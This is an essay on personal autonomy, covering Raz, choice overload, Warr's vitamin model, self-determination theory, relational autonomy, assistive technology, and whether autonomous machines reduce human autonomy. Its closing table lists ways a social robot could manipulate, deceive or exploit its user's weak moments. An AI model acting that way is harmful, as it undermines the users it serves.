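Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, addressed that question in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* summarises Raz as holding that an autonomous person has shaped her life to a significant extent and is "part-author" of it. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. By "independence" Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation, so a person who needs help with every meal can still be independent in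 this sense.

Two of Raz's imaginary cases show what he means by an adequate range of options. A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can decide only things like whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so everything she does is aimed at staying alive. Neither has an adequate range, because the man's many options are all trivial and the woman's are all momentous. An autonomous life needs both large and small decisions, with enough variety among them. By this standard, a feeding robot that asks its user to set the angle of the fork for each bite gives her many more decisions but hardly any more autonomy.

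Raz also distinguished between *satiable* principles, which can be completely fulfilled, and insatiable ones, which can always be fulfilled to a higher degree (Edward, 2022, *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*). He thought that the principle of making people happy is satiable and the principle of maximising pleasure is not. He held that all the fundamental principles of morality and politics are satiable and also *diminishing*, meaning roughly that the reasons to go further get weaker as one gets closer to fulfilling them.

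Edward doubts that Raz can be consistent about this. In later work, Raz considered a lifeguard who can reach either three drowning people or two others, but not all five. He argued that the lifeguard has a reason to save all five and should come as close to that as he can by saving the three. Edward objects that if there can be demands nobody can meet, Raz cannot rule out insatiable demands at the foundation of morality.

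The objection confuses lacking the resources to meet a demand with facing a demand that has no upper limit. The lifeguard cannot save five people today, but the demand stops at five, and a second lifeguard would make it possible to save them all. A demand to maximise pleasure has no upper limit, so nobody could ever fully meet it. An adequate range of options does have an upper limit, so a poor country that may be unable to provide it to all its citizens is like the lifeguard, and a richer country could provide it.

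If autonomy requires an adequate range of options, it is natural to ask what happens above that level. Raz's view is compatible with at least three answers:

- Further options are worth having, but nobody owes them to anyone.
- Further options make no difference.
- Further options do harm.

Someone who has had enough to eat has no claim to a second dinner, but she might still enjoy one, be indifferent to it, or regret it. When people have enough of something, the obligation to give them more ends, but whether more would be good for them is a separate question. To conclude from Raz's view that people have too much choice, one needs a further argument that the extra choice harms them.

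There are also reasons to think extra options often remain valuable. People's values change, and few can predict which of the options they now ignore will matter to them in ten years. People also disagree about how to live, so a range of options that is enough for one person may leave out the only life another would want. These reasons apply much more strongly to careers, relationships and places to live than to brands of bottled water.

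The upper limit would matter more if we judged a set of options by whether it is *optimal* rather than adequate, as Wall argues we should in *Autonomy and Options*. If a set is optimal, by definition no change would improve it, and adding an option could make it worse. Wall also thinks that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with a market that constantly removes old options. That fits Dworkin's point that new options alter old ones. Jonathan Ko's feeding robot, for example, gave him new decisions about each bite but made ramen harder to eat.

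### Schwartz and the tyranny of freedom

The claim that more choice is harmful has come mainly from psychology. In *The tyranny of freedom* (Schwartz, 2000), the psychologist Barry Schwartz argued that "freedom, autonomy, and self-determination can become excessive", and that people can then experience freedom as a kind of tyranny. He attributed this to the influence that economics and rational-choice theory have had on American society. His later book *The Paradox of Choice* made the argument famous with a story about buying jeans, in which the shop had so many cuts that a small errand took most of a day and the jeans were merely fine.

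Schwartz's explanation is that having more options makes choosing harder and gives people more good alternatives to regret passing up, even when they have chosen well. More options also raise their expectations, so an ordinary result disappoints them, and encourage them to blame themselves for that result because they could have chosen something else. At worst, they put off the decision and end up with nothing.

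The best-known evidence comes from a tasting stand in a Californian supermarket, where shoppers could try jams and received a coupon for a dollar off a jar. The American magazine Reason (2004) reported that 30 per cent of those offered six jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those offered 24. That is a large difference in sales, but a shopper who leaves without jam may be content. To count this as harm, one has to assume that she wanted jam and that the size of the display put her off.

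Later research also suggested that the result was much less general. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 studies and found that the average effect of having more options was virtually zero. In some studies people did worse with more options, in others they did better, and in others it made no difference. The results probably varied too much to be due to chance, but Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify conditions that were enough to explain the variation.

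An average of zero can mean that nothing happens, or that opposite effects cancel out. If extra options helped in half of all situations and did equal harm in the other half, the average would be zero, and a designer who relied on it would be wrong every time. In *Choice Overload* (2015), Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman tried to work out when overload occurs. They identified four conditions that matter:

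| Condition | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | Time pressure, how many features each option has, and how the options are presented |
| Complexity of the set | How attractive the options are, whether they complement each other, and whether one is clearly best |
| Uncertainty about preferences | Whether people already know what they like |
| Purpose | Whether people have to choose something or are only browsing |

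This may explain what happened at the jam stand. Someone who has never tasted exotic jams doesn't know which she prefers, and none of the 24 similar jars is obviously the best. A shopper who came in for raspberry jam would not have had this trouble. The number of options therefore matters less than Schwartz's title suggests. A shop with millions of products is usable if it has categories and a search box, but would be unusable without them.

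The studies in this field also look mostly at shopping, and over short periods. Some of the effort of choosing brings benefits later. Jonathan Ko, for instance, did the tiring work of steering the fork by hand until he found his one-button shortcut. Researchers who had measured his satisfaction before then would have recorded only the burden. But a decision that he has to repeat at every bite may bring no later benefit to make up for the effort.

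Schwartz also claimed that growing choice helps to explain why depression in the United States has risen and happiness has not. The evidence for this is poor. Before the pandemic, depression rates in other countries were mostly stable, and the American increase may be due to changes in measurement. In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), Inglehart, Foa and colleagues analysed data over time from 56 countries and concluded that how much free choice a society allows has a major effect on happiness.

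That is good evidence against the idea that free societies are making their citizens miserable, but weaker evidence that more *options* make people happier. Inglehart and colleagues used answers to a question about how much free choice and control people feel they have over their lives. Someone with a few good options might report more than someone overwhelmed by hundreds. This feeling also tends to be stronger in democratic and socially tolerant countries, where people are free to make choices much more important than which jam to buy.

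### Job autonomy as a vitamin

Peter Warr, a psychologist who studies work, proposed that autonomy at work benefits people up to a point and then harms them. His *vitamin model* compares features of a job with vitamins. In Warr's comparison, a shortage of vitamin C makes people ill, but taking more than enough has no further effect. Vitamins A and D also prevent illness, but large doses are toxic. Warr put pay and physical safety in the same group as vitamin C, and the opportunity for control, which researchers often call job autonomy, with vitamins A and D. The model therefore predicts that employees do well with a moderate amount of control and suffer with very little or a great deal.

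This might happen partly because opportunities turn into requirements. An employee who may set her own hours can enjoy doing so. If she also has to set her own targets, decide how to meet them and answer for the results, with nobody to ask, these decisions become a large part of her workload. Dworkin's points about effort and responsibility apply especially to her because, unlike the shopper, she can't ignore the decisions she doesn't want.

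Ryan and Deci also compare autonomy to a vitamin, vitamin C. The two theories are about different things, though they can seem to flatly contradict each other. Warr's "dose" is something the job supplies, such as a say over schedules and methods, while Ryan and Deci's is volition. An employee could get too much of what the job supplies and, for that reason, have too little volition.

The vitamin model predicts a curve, and the usual test is again to add a squared term and look for a peak. With a model like Warr's, this can mislead, because a parabola has to come down again after it has gone up. Suppose well-being rises with job autonomy and then levels off:

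| Job autonomy | Actual well-being | Well-being on the best-fitting parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.97 |

Nobody in this invented workplace is worse off at 5 than at 4, but with equal numbers of people at each level, the parabola peaks at about 4.2 and then falls. A researcher who looked only at the peak would wrongly report that too much autonomy is harmful. Autonomy in this example behaves like vitamin C. To show that it behaves like vitamin A, a researcher has to look separately at the people above the peak and find that their well-being declines as autonomy increases.

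Even if the decline is real, freedom may not be the cause. People with the most freedom at work are often managers or self-employed, and they may have long hours and heavy responsibilities for other reasons. If the hours and responsibilities explain the decline, reducing these people's freedom would not help them. The best evidence would come from changing how much employees decide while keeping the rest of the job the same, which is difficult because making more decisions also adds to their work.

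Patall and colleagues' meta-analysis of choice found that further options raised motivation only up to a point, which gives the general idea some support. But it concerned enjoyment of a task rather than health or exhaustion, and benefits that stop growing are consistent with either kind of vitamin.

### Ryan and Deci's reply

Ryan and Deci replied to this criticism in *Self-Regulation and the Problem of Human Autonomy* (2006), arguing that findings about excessive choice concern the number of options or decisions people face, not volition. A person with only one option can still take it wholeheartedly. On this view, people can have too many options, as Schwartz argued, but he was wrong to call this too much autonomy.

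The reply is a fair reading of most of the evidence. The shop experiment varied the number of jams on display, and nobody asked the shoppers whether they felt they were acting willingly. Warr's model is about what employees get to decide. The reply also fits Ko's wish to have the robot's collision model automated, which would have reduced his discretion but not his volition.

Self-determination theory can even explain some of Dworkin's cases better than counting options does. *Building a Science of Motivated Persons* (Ryan, Deci and colleagues) places motives on a scale from controlled to autonomous. At the controlled end, people act for rewards or to avoid punishment. Next, when their motivation is *introjected*, they act to escape guilt or shame or to protect their self-esteem. Further along, they act because they accept that something is worthwhile, and finally because it fits with their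 other values and commitments. A pregnant woman who takes a test only because she would feel guilty if she refused has more options than her grandmother had, but her motive is introjected. The theory counts that as a loss of autonomy, which agrees with Annegarn's claim about parents.

Ryan and colleagues hold that autonomy is more than a subjective feeling and also shows up in behaviour and physiology. If so, researchers can check whether people with too many options really act less willingly, instead of assuming it because they are unhappy. This partly answers the suspicion that the reply merely defines autonomy to exclude any harmful choice.

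Such a test would have to separate two routes by which extra decisions might affect people:

total effect of extra decisions = effect through volition + effect by other routes

Researchers could give some people few decisions and others many, letting half of each group choose their own workload and assigning the other half theirs. They would measure how willingly people acted and, separately, how tired they were and how well they did. If all the harm comes from reduced volition, people who willingly take on many decisions should do as well as those who take on few. If the willing ones are also exhausted, or make worse decisions by the end of the day, some of the harm does not come from reduced volition.

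Schelling's example of the union leader suggests that the second route exists. She may have fought for the power to offer a pay cut, and she may wholeheartedly endorse using it to prevent a strike. The power can cost her members money without anyone reducing her volition. The nurse who gladly accepts every extra shift is a similar case. The willingness itself is not excessive in either case, so the theory's claim still holds. But that claim does not imply that whatever people take on willingly is harmless.

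This limits how much the reply can help designers, who can control what a machine offers and demands but not whether a person uses it willingly. Even if nobody has too much volition, a robot can still have too many settings, and a software agent can ask for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests.

Ryan and Deci's reply defends the claim about autonomy by attributing any excess to the means of supporting autonomy, not to autonomy itself. Designers control only those means, and they have to find the right amount of each. In practice, then, designing for volition is much like designing for stimulation, although Peters and colleagues contrasted the two.

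The claim still gives designers a useful reason not to measure success by the number of options, an easy mistake for a team that wants to "give users control". It also gives them reason not to conclude from the jam study that users want less autonomy and would be happier if the machine took over. A person struggling with 24 jams may want better labels, a recommendation she can ignore, or someone she trusts to choose for her. She may also want all 24, because the one she likes is rarely among the six a shop would keep.

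Being able to choose also differs from having to choose, though the word "choice" tends to hide the difference. Suppose one feeding robot lets its user set the angle of the fork and picks a sensible angle if she doesn't, while another does not move until she has set one. Both give her the same power over the fork, but the second makes her use it at every bite. The shopper's arithmetic counts against the second robot and hardly at all against the first. Even the first could do harm in the ways Dworkin and Velleman describe, for example if a care agency began to blame users for spills because they could have changed the angle. The user would then have good reason to wish the setting did not exist, even if she had been happy to leave it alone.

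## How autonomy can depend on other people, and whether machines can play that part

People can avoid an unwanted decision by leaving it to someone else. A patient lets her doctor pick the treatment, and Jonathan Ko expected that on busy mornings a caregiver would sometimes feed him. People who do this depend on others, but self-determination theorists and many moral philosophers reject, for different reasons, the common view that dependence is the opposite of autonomy. If they are right, a machine that frees its user from other people's help does not necessarily make her more autonomous.

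### Clear demands from a trusted employer

According to Farnam Street's *Edward Deci*, Deci thought people see a conflict between autonomy and closeness partly because they confuse autonomy with independence. He believed a person can depend on others and be fully autonomous. Peters and colleagues write that someone "can very willingly relinquish control or embrace interdependence".

Glawe and colleagues give the example of an employer whose staff trust her. If she recognises and shares their goals and values, she can support their autonomy and still be clear about what she demands of them. Her demands come from outside the staff, but according to the theory, people can adopt a reason that somebody else gave them. Deci compared introjection, a poor way of doing this, to swallowing a rule whole, and integration, a better way, to chewing and digesting it.

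Suppose the employer wants a report by Friday. One employee writes it because he dreads disappointing the employer. Another writes it because she cares about her colleagues' work, which cannot start without it. Ryan and colleagues would call her motive integrated, because it fits her other commitments and deeper values. Both employees face the same demand, but only the second acts with full volition.

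Employers can make the better outcome more likely by explaining their demands. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Too much control?*, the psychologist Marylène Gagné recommends giving employees a reason and involving them as much as possible, so that they accept "the control that's put on them". Deci also thought that people need limits, because without them they cannot tell what others expect of them or whether they are doing well.

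Glawe and colleagues' example is an easy case, because the employer in it already wants what her staff want. *A generative legacy* (Koestner and Holding, 2020) discusses a harder one, the rules on wearing masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Someone who wore a mask because she wanted to protect others acted autonomously, even where the law required it. Koestner and Holding add that most people who refused in the name of freedom were giving in to group norms or to pressure they put on themselves. They cite no survey of refusers, and it would be hard to know this without one. But their point that people can follow a rule autonomously doesn't depend on this claim.

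Suppose the trusted employer could dismiss anyone tomorrow without giving a reason, and nobody could appeal. She has never done so, and her staff never think about it. They feel willing, so they would score high on a questionnaire about volition. Self-determination theory gives no clear reason to say that her unused power makes them less autonomous, but some philosophers think it plainly does.

### Causes and constituents

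These philosophers belong to a tradition that began with feminist criticism of autonomy. Natalie Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* that if being autonomous means rejecting close relationships, and being a woman means valuing them, then women cannot have the social and political advantages that come with being called autonomous. Many feminists therefore kept the ideal of autonomy but changed the account of it. Baumann (2008) quotes Marilyn Friedman's view that the trouble lay in "the individualistic manner of its conceptualization". Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar collected much of this work in *Relational Autonomy* (2000).

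The standard definition allows such a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as "in this way independent", but this means only that they are free from manipulation and similar influences, much as in Raz's account.

"Relational autonomy" covers two different claims. One is the causal claim that relationships develop and sustain the abilities autonomy requires. A child learns to reflect on what she wants partly because adults ask her and listen to the answer. A man with a failing memory may be able to keep to his plans only because his daughter reminds him of them. Hardly anyone denies this, and even a strict individualist can accept it, just as she can accept that people need food to think.

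The constitutive claim is that autonomy partly consists in having certain relationships, or in being free of other relationships. Two women could have exactly the same thoughts, skills and wishes, with neither wanting to leave her household. The first could leave if she chose to, but the second's relatives would stop her. The two are equally autonomous if relationships matter only because they produce certain mental abilities, but the first may be more autonomous if relationships are part of autonomy itself.

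Marina Oshana defends a strong version of the constitutive claim in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006). According to her publisher, Routledge, she holds that autonomy is largely a matter of a person's relations with others, including which relations the person is free of. For Oshana, whether people govern their own lives depends partly on what power others have over them, and not only on whether they command their own motives and are free to act on them.

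Other philosophers look for the relational part of autonomy in a person's attitudes. An essay in The Philosopher mentions proposals that an autonomous person must have self-esteem, or must see herself as other people's equal. Andrea Westlund, in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), proposes the more modest condition that autonomous people are disposed to hold themselves answerable for how they live. If someone asks such a person why she lives as she does, she treats the question as hers to answer and is ready to reply. This disposition is relational because it involves being ready for dialogue with others, but it does not commit her to any particular values.

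### A woman who chooses to serve

The usual test for these accounts is a person who willingly accepts a subservient life. Suppose a well-educated woman decides, after long thought and without threats from anyone, that her husband should make every important decision. He will choose where they live, what she spends and whom she sees. She is content with this. The accounts disagree about her:

| Account | What settles whether she is autonomous | Verdict |
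|---|---|---|
| Self-determination theory | Whether she wholeheartedly endorses her life | Yes, while she does |
| Christman | Whether she would still accept her values after reflecting on how she came by them | Yes, if she would |
| Westlund | Whether she is ready to answer for her deference when others question it | Yes, if she is |
| Oshana | Whether someone else has this much power over her life | No |

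The causal claim does not settle her case by itself, but it raises the questions of whether her upbringing taught her to question what people told her and how the marriage will affect her abilities. After ten years of deciding nothing, she may no longer be able to decide much, even if her original choice was as free as anyone's.

The philosopher John Christman objects to verdicts like Oshana's. In *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves* (2004), he calls the accounts behind them *perfectionist*, meaning they build an ideal of how people should live into the definition of autonomy. A review of his later book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a military code of honour that requires unconditional obedience. A soldier might examine that code in light of his whole life story, affirm it wholeheartedly, and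 still not count as autonomous.

Classifying the obedient wife as lacking autonomy can weaken her political voice. Liberal societies give people a say partly because they regard them as capable of governing themselves, so outsiders who think she lacks autonomy can more easily ignore what she says, even about her own situation. Christman wants efforts to free people from oppression to leave "the most room for disparate voices".

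In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) sides with Oshana against the charges of perfectionism and paternalism. A natural reply to the charge of paternalism is that describing the woman's position gives nobody permission to overrule her. If she has too little power over her life, a stranger who overrules her leaves her with even less. It would be better to make sure she has some money of her own and somewhere to go, then let her choose. This reply is weaker against the charge of perfectionism, because on Oshana's view obedience still counts against autonomy, whatever the person thinks of it.

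Real cases can be harder to classify than the invented wife. *Islamist Women’s Agency and Relational Autonomy* applies Oshana's and Westlund's theories to women in Egypt's mosque movement, whose ideal is to perfect their moral capacity. The paper argues that theories centred on self-government cannot make sense of what these women do. The women actively work on their own characters, but their aim is not self-government. The conclusion that they lack autonomy might be correct, but it would leave out most of what matters to them.

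Much of the dispute goes away if the test is whether the wife can start making her own decisions again. Carina Prunkl's definition of autonomy requires an *effective* capacity to act on one's own values. If the wife could resume deciding things next month and her husband would accept it, she still has that capacity. If he would refuse, or if the consequences of disobeying him would be too severe, she has lost it, even if she never wants to use it. This test keeps Oshana's point about other people's power without assuming that obedience is a bad way to live. It does imply that a nun who takes irrevocable vows has given up some autonomy, which seems correct and is no criticism of her. By the same test, the employer who could dismiss anyone without appeal reduces her staff's autonomy, because those who came to disagree with her would have no safe way to act on it.

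### Independence as the goal of assistive technology

The difference between autonomy and independence matters in practice for assistive technology. A United States law of 1988 defined such technology as tools to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities", and researchers have commonly counted a device as a success if its user could finish a task without anyone's help. Disability scholars reply that nobody is independent in this sense. A person who gets around alone in a powered wheelchair still relies on paved roads, electricity and repairs. *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018) proposed that designers also consider what disabled people and those around them give each other, but it left open how to choose between the goals of independence and interdependence.

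*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) offers an answer based on a review of research on the social side of disability and technology, drawn from leading computing and engineering venues from January 2011 to June 2025. The search returned 8,731 results. Keyword filters cut these to 1,599, and a manual check of titles and abstracts left 605, from which Jang selected 90 papers for close study. Jang drew 362 concepts from these papers, which the researchers grouped into 46 codes and then into six themes: identity and disclosure, communication, networks of care, do-it-yourself making, encounters with algorithms, and research methods.

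Across the themes, disabled people wanted both more control and more support from others, and often the same person wanted both in the same situation. Yet the papers frequently used "autonomy" to mean independence. In one study, a smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred to work things out with them. But relying on the watch could also help families avoid quarrels, because they could blame it for unpopular decisions, such as limits on screen time.

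Jang and colleagues conclude that what matters most is who sets the terms. They call the power to do so *relational sovereignty*: a disabled person's recognised authority to decide when to act alone, when to rely on others, and on what conditions. They separate this from the question of whether she has help, which gives four situations:

| | Others set the terms | The person's own terms stand |
|---|---|---|
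| **Acting alone** | People who don't speak in social virtual reality end up isolated, because the platforms favour speech | People with chronic illnesses can withdraw to rest without losing later support |
| **Acting with others** | Families wait months for an insurer to approve a child's device | People who stutter can signal "I'm not done" in a video meeting, and the software makes fluent speakers wait |

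On this scheme, people are dependent whenever others dictate the terms and they cannot negotiate or refuse, even if they have no help. The aim of design is therefore to move people from the left column to the right and let them choose the row. If Ko asked a caregiver to feed him and she did, he would be in the bottom right. If a care agency cancelled the visit and left him with the robot, he would be in the top left, even though he would score higher on a scale of independence.

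Jang and colleagues also think a person should have authority over what counts as success. A communication aid that produces more words per minute still fails a user who wanted to be sarcastic at the right moment. In one of the studies they reviewed, people who used such aids valued humour and teasing more than speed.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Jang chose the 90 papers partly because they discussed independence and interdependence at length, so it is unsurprising that the tension between the two kept turning up, and the papers cannot show how common it is among disabled people. The examples in the left column are mostly things that happened to people, while those in the right column are largely proposals, such as meeting controls that people who stutter helped to design. These proposals show what some people want, but not yet how well it works.

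The matrix also leaves out the helper's terms. Ko may decide that a caregiver should feed him at midnight, but she may want to be asleep. When two people depend on each other, neither can have full authority over the arrangement, so they need terms that both can accept. A robot doesn't need sleep, and its user never has to feel that they are imposing on it. This appeals to people who are tired of asking for help, but it is also a reason to doubt whether depending on a robot is a relationship in the sense that Mackenzie, Oshana and the others had in mind.

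### A machine's place in a decision

Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that a machine can belong to the network of relationships that supports a person's autonomy. They use decision theory to explain how. In their example, a woman is choosing health insurance for the next ten years. She goes through five steps:

1. She lists the actions open to her: a premium plan, a basic plan or no insurance.
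2. She lists the states of the world that matter: either she will have health problems or she won't.
3. She gives each combination a number, its *utility*, for how good or bad it would be by her own standards.
4. She gives each state a probability. She thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of health problems.
5. She applies a decision rule. Hers is to multiply each utility by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total, its *expected utility*.

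| | Health problems (20%) | No health problems (80%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium plan | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic plan | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

She therefore goes without insurance. A very cautious person, using a different rule that compares only the worst outcome of each action, would take the basic plan, because its worst outcome is 4 and the others' are 3 and 0.

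On an individualistic view, the woman's decision is autonomous if she fills in the table by herself. Kempt and colleagues reply that nobody really does this, because people's values and expectations come partly from those around them. They add that people who try to decide alone predictably care too much about money they would have to spend now and too little about their future health, and have trouble understanding small probabilities. A doctor can tell her which risks to think about, friends who have been ill can describe what it was like, and her family may help her see how much risk she can stand.

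A machine can help in similar ways, for instance with a chart that makes a 20 per cent risk easier to grasp. Kempt and colleagues hold that such help supports autonomy if the finished table represents the woman's underlying values and beliefs more authentically. A helper who removes options, or attaches rewards and penalties to them, is not giving this kind of help. Neither is software that fills in the table for her from a profile.

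Changing the numbers in their example reveals a difficulty. Correcting the woman's estimate of her risk would rarely change her decision, because going without insurance remains the best choice until the chance of health problems reaches 7 ÷ 13, or about 54 per cent. Her utilities are another matter. She gave illness without insurance a value of 0. If she came to think it was much worse, with a value of *u*, she would prefer the basic plan when:

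0.2 × u + 0.8 × 10 < 4.8, which means u < −16

So if an app showed her a vivid story about hospital bills, and this moved that one number from 0 to −17, she would buy a policy. The story may have helped her see what she had cared about all along, or it may have given her a new fear. The table would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the app supported her autonomy or interfered with it. Kempt and colleagues acknowledge that using technology in decisions can make it harder to tell legitimate support from undue influence.

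In Kempt and colleagues' other main example, a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community is inclined to have an abortion but cannot discuss it with her family or most of her friends, because she fears they would reject her. A chatbot could help her think through what she wants, plan her finances and find out about clinics. They suggest that a machine may be especially valuable to someone whose human relationships are oppressive, because it can give that person a moment of reflection that those relationships do not.

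This is an imagined case, so it shows only that such help is possible. It fits the causal claim well, since the chatbot would help sustain the woman's ability to decide for herself. It gives less support to a constitutive claim about machines. In Oshana's terms, her family's power over her limits her autonomy, and the conversation would not reduce that power unless she used what she had learned to get away from them. Westlund's account is more favourable to the chatbot. If the chatbot asked the woman why she wanted an abortion, she could practise answering for her choice before anyone hostile demanded that she defend it. But the readiness to answer would be hers, and a machine that prompted it would still be a cause of her autonomy rather than part of it.

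Kempt and colleagues conclude that "we should not automate our relations", but that relational autonomy can benefit from automation elsewhere. They do not go as far as saying that machines can form meaningful relationships with people. Their position is sensible, but weaker than their claim that machines can be among a person's "significant relations".

Alfrink (2025), in *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, instead sees AI as part of the relations among people and institutions, and warns that treating it as an independent actor shields it from scrutiny. On this view, the pregnant woman's relationship is partly with the company that runs the chatbot.

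### One-sided dependence and commercial interests

Kempt and colleagues argue that a machine's part must be limited. It matches a user's words with patterns from other people, rather than judging her character as a friend would. They also argue that it cannot be trustworthy in the way a person can, because it has no interests of its own and nobody can sensibly blame it for a mistake. The point about judging character may weaken as machines become better at modelling individual users, but the points about interests and blame depend less directly on how capable the machine is.

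Tampere University's *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* makes a related point with the example of a walker whose path is blocked by a pushy salesperson, a fallen tree or a broken delivery robot. All three stop her equally well. She can demand that the salesperson respect her and let her pass, but it makes no sense to demand this of the tree or the robot. If the robot keeps getting in her way, she has to complain to the people who built it or sent it out.

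A relationship can support a person's autonomy even if it is one-sided. A baby gives his parents little in return for their care, but that care helps him become a person who can run his own life. A machine, however, does not choose to help, as a human carer can. According to Ryan and colleagues, people feel more gratitude and closeness towards helpers they see as acting willingly. If that is right, help from a robot may leave a person's need for relatedness unmet even when the robot does everything she asked. In self-determination theory, relatedness also includes giving to others, and a feeding robot needs nothing that its user could give.

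Dependence on a machine can also feel unlike dependence on the trusted employer. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports that software engineering students who relied on AI described their work as empty and hollow. One said, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did." The researchers interpret these accounts as suggesting that the students lacked both autonomy and a sense of competence, and they note that deadlines and imposed goals can lead people to act for external reasons. Their interpretation suggests that people find it hard to endorse their reliance when they feel unable to manage without it.

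The employer's demands were compatible with her staff's autonomy partly because she shared their goals, but a company may not share its users' goals. Calvo and colleagues point out that a company whose real customers are advertisers has to serve its users only as far as this helps it serve the advertisers. Its algorithms then represent other people's interests, and users who take them for impartial extensions of themselves are mistaken. In the insurance example, it matters a great deal whether the app earns a commission. Even if its chart is accurate and its story is true, the company could have picked them because they sell policies. The pregnant woman needs to know who can read what she types. A friend might betray her too, but she has some idea of whom her friend is loyal to.

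Kempt and colleagues are optimistic about the related problem of biased algorithms, partly because conclusive studies of the danger were lacking. A lack of studies is weak support for that optimism, just as it is weak support for the claim that nobody can have too much autonomy. They are more cautious about human ties, which they say technology cannot and should not replace. Much depends on whether people use a machine to reach each other or have to accept it in place of other people. During the pandemic, many people used technology to keep their relationships going. Jang and colleagues, by contrast, found that technologies and policies that pushed disabled people towards self-reliance often frustrated their need for relatedness.

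The same machine can support human relationships or take their place. If a feeding robot lets Ko's caregiver sit down and eat with him, it adds to their relationship, but an agency could also treat the robot as a reason to send the caregiver home. The chatbot might help the pregnant woman find a doctor and someone she can safely talk to, or it might make her isolation bearable enough that she stops looking for them.

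## Whether machine autonomy reduces human autonomy

A feeding robot could give Jonathan Ko more company or less, depending largely on how an agency uses it. A more direct worry is that people lose autonomy simply because machines do more without them. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warn in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019) that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy". They want people to restrict machine autonomy, to be able to reverse it, and to choose freely which decisions to delegate.

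Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, takes Floridi and Cowls to be describing a zero-sum game, in which whatever the machine gains the person loses:

human autonomy + machine autonomy = a fixed total

That is a stronger claim than the warning, which is only that one "may" undermine the other. Bayouth and colleagues came closer to it in 1997, when they wrote of a potential "transfer" of human autonomy to machines. If the total were fixed, every improvement in a machine's ability to work alone would take some autonomy from people, and designers could decide only how much.

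### The friend who does the shopping

Prunkl argues that a machine does not reduce human autonomy merely by operating without supervision. She considers authenticity and agency separately. AI systems can make people's beliefs and values less authentic by showing them personalised, manipulative content, but they can also help people think through a complicated decision or notice their own biases. Prunkl thinks the effect depends on how people design and use a system.

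Agency is a harder case, because a person who delegates a task no longer carries it out. Prunkl imagines that Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. He buys what he likes or what he thinks she needs. Sarah has no say in what he buys, but nobody forced her to ask him, and she doesn't have to eat the food. Prunkl concludes that people keep their autonomy when they delegate voluntarily and with informed consent, and she thinks this applies to AI almost unchanged.

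Prunkl then asks what would follow if Sarah had no time to shop and had to ask John. She concedes that "voluntary" does not describe this choice well. Like the relational theorists, she answers that dependence does not by itself destroy autonomy. She says what matters is whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible.

This answer changes the question. Suppose one Sarah has no time because she is looking after a new baby, and another because her employer makes her work every evening. The second Sarah's dependence on John is harder to defend, but both women have equally few options, and Prunkl's definition of agency requires real options. A better answer is that Sarah had already lost some agency before she asked John, and his help gives some of it back because she can now eat. On this view, delegating out of necessity does no harm, but whatever made it necessary might. This reasoning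 works for John, who did not make Sarah busy, but not for a delivery robot so popular that the local shop closed its doors to customers, because the robot would have helped make delegation necessary.

Prunkl accepts that autonomous systems can harm human autonomy. An automated loan refusal can prevent an applicant from doing much of what they had planned, and a recommendation algorithm can keep people on a platform longer than they would approve of on reflection. She denies only that the systems do this *because* they are autonomous. One way to test this is to imagine that a person had to approve each step. If a bank clerk signed every refusal the software produced, the applicants would be just as badly off, so the lack of supervision is not what harms them.

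"No inherent trade-off" is a modest conclusion, because a single case in which a machine gains autonomy and nobody loses any is enough to establish it. It would still be true if most real machines reduced their users' autonomy, so designers also need to know which machines do.

### Tea, neckties and schools

Formosa describes a case in which both human and machine autonomy increase. Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself, would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. Her robot makes the tea and finds its own way across the room without stepping on the cat's tail. If the robot had no autonomy, Sally would have to steer it by remote control. She would have more control over the robot, but she would have to put down the novel she wants to read.

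Formosa also imagines a businessman, Sam, whose robot picks out his shirt and tie and orders his taxi, which gives him time to read documents before a meeting. He contrasts these cases with a real system called Corti, which listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller may be at risk of a heart attack. If Corti decided by itself whether to send an ambulance, an important decision would pass from the operator to the machine, as the zero-sum view predicts.

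Formosa goes on to list three ways in which social robots could raise their users' autonomy and five in which they could lower it:

| What changes | How a robot could raise autonomy | How a robot could lower autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile goals within the user's reach | It does chores that stood in the way | It makes important decisions for her |
| The skills and self-trust that autonomy requires | It encourages her, or frees time for learning | She loses practice and stops trusting her own judgement |
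| Authenticity of her choices | It delays an order she gives in the grip of strong emotion, or points out a bias | It makes her feel watched, repeats stereotypes, or exploits her weak moments |
| Security of her autonomy | | A faulty update, or a company's pursuit of profit, can take away help she relies on |
| Respect for her autonomy | | It manipulates or deceives her |

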